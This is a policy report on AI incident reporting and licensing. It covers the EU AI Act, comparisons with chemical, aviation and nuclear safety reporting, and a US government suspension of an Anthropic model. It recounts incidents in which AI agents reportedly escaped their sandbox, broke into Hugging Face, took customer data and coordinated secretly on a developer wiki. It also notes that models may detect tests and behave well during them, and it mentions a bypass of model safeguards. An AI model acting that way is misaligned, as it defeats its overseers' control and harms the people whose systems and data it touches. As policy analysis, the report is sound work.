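On the same day in October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel also discussed AI that improves itself and whether people will still be able to monitor future models. The Commission has so far announced no fine and no order to change or withdraw a model.

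### Why OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, who is a member of the Scientific Panel, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in but may not require a developer to report the next one. The text of the Act plausibly supports both claims, because the duty to report depends on what harm an incident causes and on whether the model is on the market.

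The definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, requires that an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and it is hard to argue that the intrusion irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The third result is the most likely to apply. If the customer datasets that OpenAI's agents accessed contained Europeans' personal data, the intrusion may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Whether an incident is reportable would then depend on what data the files happened to contain.

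OpenAI had less room to argue under the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the incidents with a five-day deadline. But the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act and cannot add to the Act's definition. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

The market condition may matter even more. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI's internal research model might fit that description, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already a public product, so the exclusion did not clearly cover the incident. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply at all. The lawyers Constantin cites likewise believe that the research exemption puts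 testing in general outside the office's authority.

The Act offers two answers to this argument, but both have limits. It requires companies to reduce risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. However, that duty is easiest to apply to models that a company later sells. The Act also says that the research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which seems to describe an attack on a real company. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and this attack was not a planned trial.

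Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies should not assume the law exempts models they keep in-house. The Act's preamble supports this warning. It treats a company's own model as being on the market when the company builds it into a product, and exempts only purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might therefore be covered. The passage applies less clearly to a research model under evaluation. One could argue that the model affected people's rights when it took their data, but it would be odd to treat its escape as placing it on the market.

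Bastians and Herbosch seem right that coverage here owes a good deal to luck. A company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released, and the Act's application is least certain for unreleased models.

### Did OpenAI report more than it owed?

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic about its own, before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI announced its role a day after confirming it, so it must have contacted the Commission within about a day, well before the Code's five-day deadline. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI even if it had not reported the incident.

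The suggestion that OpenAI has reported more than the law required comes from a different case, in which its agents took over DseWiki, a German collaborative site for software developers. The agents used it as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when.

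In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds that the wiki incident fits none of the four kinds of harm. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and filling a neglected website with agents' messages is not serious damage to property. Hennis suggests that OpenAI reported it anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and because under the Code a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

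This strengthens Bastians and Herbosch's worry, although they are writing about another event. The wiki did almost no harm, but it was a better warning than the break-in because it began two months earlier and showed agents coordinating in places where they were not supposed to be. If Hennis is right, the Act let OpenAI decide whether to tell officials about the wiki.

However, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident the same month, which involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

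The Commission could clarify some of this, but its draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers only "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes uses such as screening job applicants. The draft expressly excludes the duty on the most capable models. For those models, the Commission has published a reporting template, which helps a company that has already decided to report.

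Unlike the Act, the Code mentions near misses. According to Hennis, it does so in three places, requiring companies to consider near misses when identifying risks, reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest the risks are no longer acceptable, and update their report on a model for the same reason. The AI Office receives the updated report, so it may eventually learn of a near miss that the company took seriously, but it won't learn of one that the company dismissed, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with the alert in June.

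### A small office and a large task

Critics who want stronger rules accept that the office's powers are adequate as written but doubt that it can use them. In late November, almost four months after enforcement began, Fischer and Presta (2026) still described companies in *AI Goes Off Script* as the ones who decide how, when and what to report.

The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, puts the number working on enforcement at about 35. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, which would roughly double the enforcement staff. According to Soares, the Commission has only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank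 Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

METR's investigators struggled with the records of a single attack, so an office with a few dozen specialists for about ten frontier developers could perhaps manage one such investigation at a time. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on those developers and not to ignore biological weapons or loss of control just because there has been no "warning shot" in either area.

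Outside information could make up for some of the shortage. The office has opened an anonymous whistleblower channel that contractors can use, whereas SB 53's protections do not cover them. A separate complaints tool is open to the public, but Help Net Security notes that it excludes the duties on general-purpose models, so an outsider who found evidence like the messages on DseWiki could not use the tool to accuse a developer of breaking those duties.

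### The burden on Europe and the reaction in Washington

The opposite objection is that the Act burdens European companies while the leading developers are elsewhere. The EU has partly conceded this. The Digital Omnibus, a simplification package the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It did not delay enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models.

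That was a sensible place to draw the line, because the postponed rules would have applied to many ordinary businesses, whereas the duties on systemic risk apply to a handful of very large developers. Mistral is the most prominent European one. Complying with several countries' rules still costs money, and Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU should make its paperwork usable by regulators elsewhere, so that companies can test and document a model just once.

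The package also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq, officials investigating these systems can inspect a company's premises and interview people. The office's powers over models themselves don't include such inspections, so it may find it easier to inspect a company's premises when investigating a chatbot than when investigating the unreleased model that will replace it.

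European businesses have more to fear from a successful enforcement action than from the paperwork. Weijdema thinks an order to stop using a system until it is proven compliant could hurt more than a fine. If the Commission withdrew a leading American model from the market, thousands of European companies might lose a tool they depend on, while their competitors abroad kept it. Both officials and the developer will know this when the Commission considers an order.

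Officials will also be thinking about how Washington might react. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission had fined Google despite earlier threats, so pressure from Washington does not always work. But a competition case can take years without anyone being hurt by the delay. With a dangerous model, officials might have days to decide whether to risk a trade dispute, based on evidence that the developer contests and they have had little time to check.

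## Reporting and licensing in chemicals, aviation and nuclear power

The AI reporting laws are too new to have much of a record, but governments have collected safety reports from chemical plants, pilots and nuclear reactors for decades. Bommasani and colleagues drew on similar histories, from consumer products and energy, in the advice that led to California's law. In these three industries, reporting has worked best alongside compulsory standards. Reporting failed badly at Three Mile Island, where the regulator had the reports but did not understand them.

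### Counting toxic releases

In December 1984, gas leaking from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law on planning for chemical emergencies. A last-minute addition required manufacturers to tell the public which toxic chemicals they released. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) recounts that neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in this requirement, because disclosure seemed weak compared with legal limits on pollution.

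Under the Toxics Release Inventory, a factory with at least ten full-time employees must report its yearly releases of each listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The EPA publishes the figures in a database. Most of the releases are intentional and legal, so the inventory is more like routine test reporting than incident reporting.

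Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. They fell by 37% by 1993, then by about 2% a year. Kraft (2014) cites EPA figures showing a decline of more than 60% by 2011 for the chemicals on the original list.

It is unclear how much of this is due to disclosure, because nobody tracked these releases before 1987 and there is no earlier trend to compare with. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* adds that only factories subject to the inventory have to supply data, so there is no unregulated group to show what would have happened without it.

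Other causes also contributed to the decline. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and releases into the air kept falling steadily afterwards. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the reduction in releases to rivers and lakes. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA. Factories produced slightly more toxic waste in 1999 than in 1991, although their output had grown much faster. They released less of the waste partly because they recycled and treated more of it.

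*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) studied oil refineries, which reported some of the largest reductions in toxic releases. Bui found that disclosure may have contributed, but much of the reduction was a by-product of ordinary limits on other air pollutants, because equipment that removes those pollutants often removes toxic ones too. Refineries were also cleaner in states that set their own targets for toxic releases. She concluded that disclosure most probably worked by giving state and local governments the information they needed to regulate. The study covers only one industry, and states that set targets may differ in other ways, but its conclusion supports reporting as a first step toward regulation more than it supports reporting alone.

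Earlier studies had suggested that investors pushed companies to cut pollution, because the share prices of heavy polluters fell when the EPA published its data. Bui points out that every company's figures came out on the same day, so those studies had treated one event as if it were many independent ones. After she corrected for this, the effect on oil companies' share prices was no longer statistically significant.

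Part of the reported decline may not be real. A factory that cuts its use of a chemical from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 can stop reporting, so its releases disappear from the database even though they have barely changed. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, which no one has shown, the 46% decline would shrink to about 28%.

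The figures are also self-reported, and the government checks few of them. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) tested lead reports with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many natural sets of numbers. Invented or carelessly estimated figures tend to break this rule. The reports became more accurate around the time the EPA changed its lead rules in 2001. Errors can also make a factory look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter looked into alarming figures for cancer-causing emissions in Portland and found they were false. They were on the EPA's public website, yet they had led to no public outcry or enforcement.

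Still, disclosure probably did some good. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that ranked polluters by area and let users fax a company's president. The head of the chemical manufacturers' trade association soon warned its members that they would have to cut further. Scorecard could rank factories because the law made them all report the same quantities on a standard form. California's AI law asks developers for safety frameworks in their own words, which are much harder to compare.

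No study reliably estimates how much of the decline disclosure caused. The inventory is good evidence that publishing numbers can help reduce a steady, measurable harm, especially when regulators use them. It provides much less evidence about rare disasters, because a factory's ordinary emissions do not show whether it is about to have an accident like Bhopal.

### A $45,273 penalty

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990 to investigate chemical accidents, but the board did not require companies to report accidents directly to it until 2020, according to JD Supra. Operators must now report an accidental release to the board within eight hours if it causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage.

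On 8 June 2023, a natural gas leak in San Jose, California, seriously injured an employee of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, who spent the night in hospital. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board announces ‘first-ever enforcement action’ on reporting rule* notes that the company missed the eight-hour deadline for reporting the accident to the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). It still failed to report after the board told it to, according to the CSB's *EPA Reaches First-Ever Accidental Release Rule Settlement with Pacific Gas & Electric* (2025). The board cannot fine anyone, so it referred the case to the EPA. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $45,273, about one minute of its revenue, in the first enforcement action completed under the rule.

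The board's chairman said that most companies comply willingly. That may be true, but a regulator cannot easily count unreported accidents. The penalty is too small to affect a large utility's decisions. The eight-hour deadline is strict compared with the 15 days that California usually allows AI developers, but companies have little reason to meet it if missing it has few consequences. Reilly (2025), in *EPA touts first-ever deal under accidental toxic release rule*, reported that the White House had by then proposed abolishing the board by the end of September 2026.

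### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

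The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon realised that pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved before it shares the lessons. It also returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keeps a copy only if the report describes a crime or an accident.

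The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from radar records. It can then make a formal finding against the pilot, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets all of these conditions, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
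- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

This protection is narrow. A pilot who reports drifting to the wrong altitude keeps their licence, but one who flies drunk or crashes is not protected. The time limit also encourages people to report before they know whether anyone else has noticed the mistake.

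NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. Analysts read them and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem. By April 2026 they had issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The system also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical phases of flight.

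No one knows how many crashes the system has prevented, and NASA says that prevented accidents are "unknowable". Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people are more likely to report some kinds of mistake than others. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, radar and training also improved.

Aviation also never relied on reporting alone. Manufacturers need the FAA's approval for their designs and production, and pilots need licences. The immunity does not remove any other duty to report, and investigators still examine accidents. Companies have a similar arrangement, described in the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), under which the FAA normally forgoes enforcement if they find a violation, disclose it and fix it promptly. The FAA can be lenient about an honest mistake partly because it has already checked the aircraft and the pilot.

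### What happens when reports lead to punishment

Aviation safety reporting can decline quickly, as it did in Denmark and the Netherlands. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its safety reports. The following year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by Christensen (2007). In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident in which the crew of a Delta airliner had to abandon their take-off because another plane was being towed across the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' reports still fell by half, and the head of the Dutch air traffic control agency said, "We are still suffering because of it," according to Moxon.

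In 2001, Denmark changed its law to make reporting compulsory, ban officials from disclosing the reports, and protect people from prosecution based on what they had reported. Reports about flights rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The reports helped officials notice a pattern of near misses on runways.

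The Danish figures measure reports, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Denmark also introduced the duty and the protections together, so it is unclear which did more to increase reporting. Part of the increase may have been a recovery. If officials were comparing the new system with the low level of 1998, a 75% rise would have brought reports back to only about 88% of the 1996 level. But people in two countries stopped reporting soon after it became dangerous for them, which is hard to explain except by that danger.

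People who are punished for what they report learn to stop reporting problems, and eventually to stop looking for them. Kolt and colleagues feared that AI developers would do the same. Denmark made it illegal not to report and protected those who did from punishment. SB 53 also requires reporting, but it doesn't protect a developer that reports promptly from other penalties.

A narrow immunity on the American model might have helped in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. It could have protected OpenAI if the company had promptly reported the June alert, before any outsider had been harmed, while leaving it fully liable for the attack itself. Too broad an immunity would be risky, however, because an AI company can gain a great deal from skipping a precaution, whereas a pilot gains little from flying at the wrong altitude. A company should not be able to escape penalties just by filing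 a report. Excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders, as the FAA does, would remove much of this risk.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. The pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that operators watched to judge how much water the system held. The operators assumed there was plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling. Water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing the remaining water into the tank. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the mistake did no serious damage.

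Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this one running close to full power. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators reduced the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and water escaped for more than two hours. The accident badly damaged much of the core.

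President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island's *The Need for Change* (1979) found that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been a minor incident. Several people had already tried to warn them:

| Date | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC did not tell the utilities |
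| February 1978 | A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clear instructions | The company sent none |
| April 1978 | Babcock & Wilcox received an analysis of the problem by an engineer at another utility | It took nine months to reply and did not tell its customers |
| March 1979 | An NRC inspector took the issue to two of the agency's commissioners after some five months of getting nowhere | The accident happened a week later |

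The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had written that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. The Kemeny Commission found that valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before Three Mile Island, and that the company had not told its customers about those failures either.

Davis-Besse got through the first three of the five steps from an event to its prevention: the rules covered the event, people noticed it, and the regulator heard about it a year and a half before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC published a description, but listed the event as a "valve malfunction" and left out the operators' mistake, which other operators needed to know about. According to the Kemeny Commission, the agency had no formal system for reviewing event reports and relied on individual staff to remember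 earlier ones and spot patterns. In *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (1979), published two months before the accident, Congress's auditors at GAO urged the agency to improve how it assessed the reports.

Staff at Three Mile Island might not have read even a better bulletin. Analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants and took months to pass some of them on. The training department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

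The NRC also had far more power than California's emergency office has over AI developers. It could have ordered every utility to change its procedures, but that power didn't help because the agency hadn't understood the warning. After the accident, the NRC began reviewing event reports systematically for signs of more serious accidents to come. According to a later NRC status report, its list of reforms to consider also included substantial penalties for utilities that fail to report safety information. Denmark also penalises failure to report.

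### A licensed accident

Three Mile Island also complicates the case for licensing. The NRC had licensed the reactor to operate 13 months before the accident, around the time the Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote his warning.

The licensing review had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a huge pipe breaking, and required the applicant to consider only one failure at a time. It looked most closely at equipment labelled "safety-related". Neither the valve that stuck open nor the backup valve behind it had that label, because each backed up the other. The commission concluded that the industry had come to treat compliance with the regulations as if it were safety.

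Timing weakened the review as well. A utility needed a permit to build a plant and, years later, a licence to operate it. The full safety review came at the second stage. By then the utility had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and officials were reluctant to demand major changes. Requiring approval for an AI model only after training would create similar pressure.

However, licensing also helped limit the harm. The regulator required the reactor to have emergency cooling and a strong containment building, and most of the radioactive material stayed inside. One projection for the commission put the expected number of cancer deaths at 0.7 among some two million people living nearby, far too few to detect. The main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental stress. The accident cost at least $1 billion, while the NRC proposed to fine the utility $155,000, the most the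 law allowed, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*.

### What nuclear licensing costs

Nuclear licensing has large direct costs. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its design for approval. Only part of that is a cost of regulation, because it includes engineering that any careful company would have had to do. NuScale applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC finished its technical review in 2020 and certified the design in 2023.

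Licensing can cost much more indirectly, through delay. A utility that has borrowed $5 billion at 7% pays $350 million in interest for each year its reactor is delayed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements on plants already under construction, and utilities had to redesign and rebuild parts of them. Critics blame the agency for much of the rise in costs that ended the American nuclear boom. They add that utilities burned more coal as a result, and that air pollution from coal has killed far more people than American reactors have.

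Other evidence suggests that licensing was only one of several causes of rising nuclear construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. Some of the extra supervision was there to satisfy the regulator's inspectors, so regulation contributed to these costs too. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

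The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia ran into serious problems after they were licensed. The licence application took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012. Building the first reactor then took more than eleven years, and the cost of the pair rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The main contractor went bankrupt during construction. Experience abroad is also evidence against blaming licensing itself for high costs. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose far less in many other countries and fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors but built the same designs repeatedly.

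No study has cleanly separated the cost of licensing from other costs. Stable rules are probably affordable when applied to a repeated design, while changing the rules for half-finished projects is probably ruinously expensive. That is discouraging for AI, where designs and the understanding of their dangers change every few months.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Aviation reporting depends on a steady supply of small mistakes, and AI now produces enough of them to support a similar system. Many of the incidents that METR and California's lawyers have counted did little harm, but some may resemble a future disaster as closely as the earlier incident at Davis-Besse resembled the accident at Three Mile Island. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but there are only about ten frontier developers, so anyone in the industry could probably guess which company had filed an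 unusual report. Confidentiality would therefore have to rest more on legal protection than on anonymity.

The science of AI is less settled than that of nuclear reactors. An engineer who knew how a reactor had behaved at 9% power could work out how it would probably behave at full power, but nobody can reliably predict how an AI model will behave when it is trained with ten times the compute. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and say that it lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. This makes it harder for a licensing office to know what to approve, and equally hard for the recipient of a report to interpret it.

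Reactors also change slowly. A lesson from 1977 still applied in 1979 because the same kind of plant still used the same valves, and it would have applied for decades. In AI, a company can replace its best model more than once in 13 months. Lessons about a particular model may be out of date before a regulator finishes studying them, though lessons about sandboxes, monitoring and ignored alerts should last longer.

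AI differs most from these industries in how far the harm can spread. People living near a toxic release can complain about it, and at Three Mile Island most of the radioactive material stayed behind concrete and steel even though the operators, the manufacturer and the regulator had all made mistakes. A stolen or escaped model can be copied to any country within hours. An AI developer's closest equivalent to a containment building is a sandbox, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs more than once.

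## Government approval of models: the United States since June 2026

No American law requires a licence for an AI model. But in June 2026 the federal government began deciding when and to whom companies could offer their most capable models. Until then, licensing frontier models had only been proposed, in academic papers and a few bills. The papers had already described many of the problems that the government's improvised version soon ran into.

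### What a government could license

A licence can cover a developer, a training run or a release, and each gives officials something different to examine.

| What needs approval | What officials can examine | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, staff, safety procedures, past conduct | How a particular new model behaves |
| The training run | Planned computing, expected abilities, protection of the weights | The model itself, which does not exist yet |
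| The release | The finished model and its safeguards | Harm during training and internal use |

A model is easiest to judge at release, because officials can test it. But approval at release comes late, and officials may be as reluctant to demand changes as they were at Three Mile Island. Requiring approval before training avoids that problem, but officials then have to judge the model from forecasts.

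Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted governments to set safety standards, require registration and reports, and enforce the standards, with licensing as the strictest option they considered. Companies would need permission to release frontier models widely, and perhaps to develop them. The standards would require companies to assess their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, base the terms of release on the risks, and watch for new dangers afterwards. The group, which included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

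In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) doubted that governments could make licensing work. A licence needs a test that an applicant can fail, but researchers had not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe. Agencies lacked the staff to judge the evidence, and strict entry requirements might protect existing companies from competition. Guha and colleagues preferred to start with incident reporting, so that governments could learn which dangers were real.

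Evaluators can now measure hacking ability fairly directly, with tests such as ExploitGym, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release. Tests for loss of control are much less reliable, because a model may detect a test and behave well during it. A licensing office could therefore make a reasonable decision today about the risk of cyberattacks, but its decision about the risk of losing control would be partly a guess.

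The rules also have to set a deadline for officials to answer and specify what happens if they miss it. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, an understaffed office can block a model just by being slow. Treating it as approval would let a company get a model approved by submitting more material than officials have time to read. Under existing American law, an agency must normally give written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it before taking a licence away, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

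### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April how well Mythos Preview could find software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. The public could wait more than 30 days, because the government's access comes before the release to those partners.

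This threshold depends on what a model can do, so unlike a limit of 10^26 operations, it does not become less effective as training becomes more efficient. But developers have to ask the government whether they have crossed it, because they cannot look it up.

The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that a draft rejected in May allowed the government 90 days, and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to Just Security, a legal journal, Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order, because licensing requires a statute and the order invoked none.

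Supporters saw the order as formalising what companies already did. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, compares it to an OpenAI programme that gives cybersecurity specialists early access to new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order, though it disclaims licensing, also creates the government benchmark that a workable licensing system would need. That benchmark is much of what Guha and colleagues had found missing, but it covers only hacking. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing also covers biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

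### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend software. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

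At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

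Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

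Anthropic answered that it had seen only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same task on eight less capable models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

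Anthropic's argument is stronger on the public evidence, because its claim is specific and others can check it, while the government has published nothing comparable. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic says that CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the ban, also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. No independent body with access to both sides' evidence decided who was right.

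Another official, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. This is a more convincing reason for a delay because it doesn't depend on how bad the Amazon bypass was. But it would apply equally to any other model with the same abilities, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on those.

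On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. This reporting arrangement goes beyond SB 53 in some respects, but it applies only to Anthropic, and the two sides negotiated it in private.

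### Was using the model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this is legally difficult because export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology. A foreigner who uses Fable 5 gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code. Commerce had also earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

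The department could argue that a rival with enough of a model's answers can use them to train a copy, a technique called distillation. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail because the rules do not treat a theoretical chance of extracting technology as a release. The essay also describes the choice of regulation as odd, because the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the ban covered citizens of every foreign country.

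Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, but points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, a step that would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

Export law is attractive in an emergency because Congress exempted it from most of the procedural rules and the ordinary court review that apply to other agencies. Commerce could therefore act within hours, and Anthropic had no ordinary right to reasons, a hearing or an appeal. The European Commission must evaluate a model before acting, which is fairer to the company but much too slow for an attack already under way.

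### OpenAI's limited release and the unpublished framework

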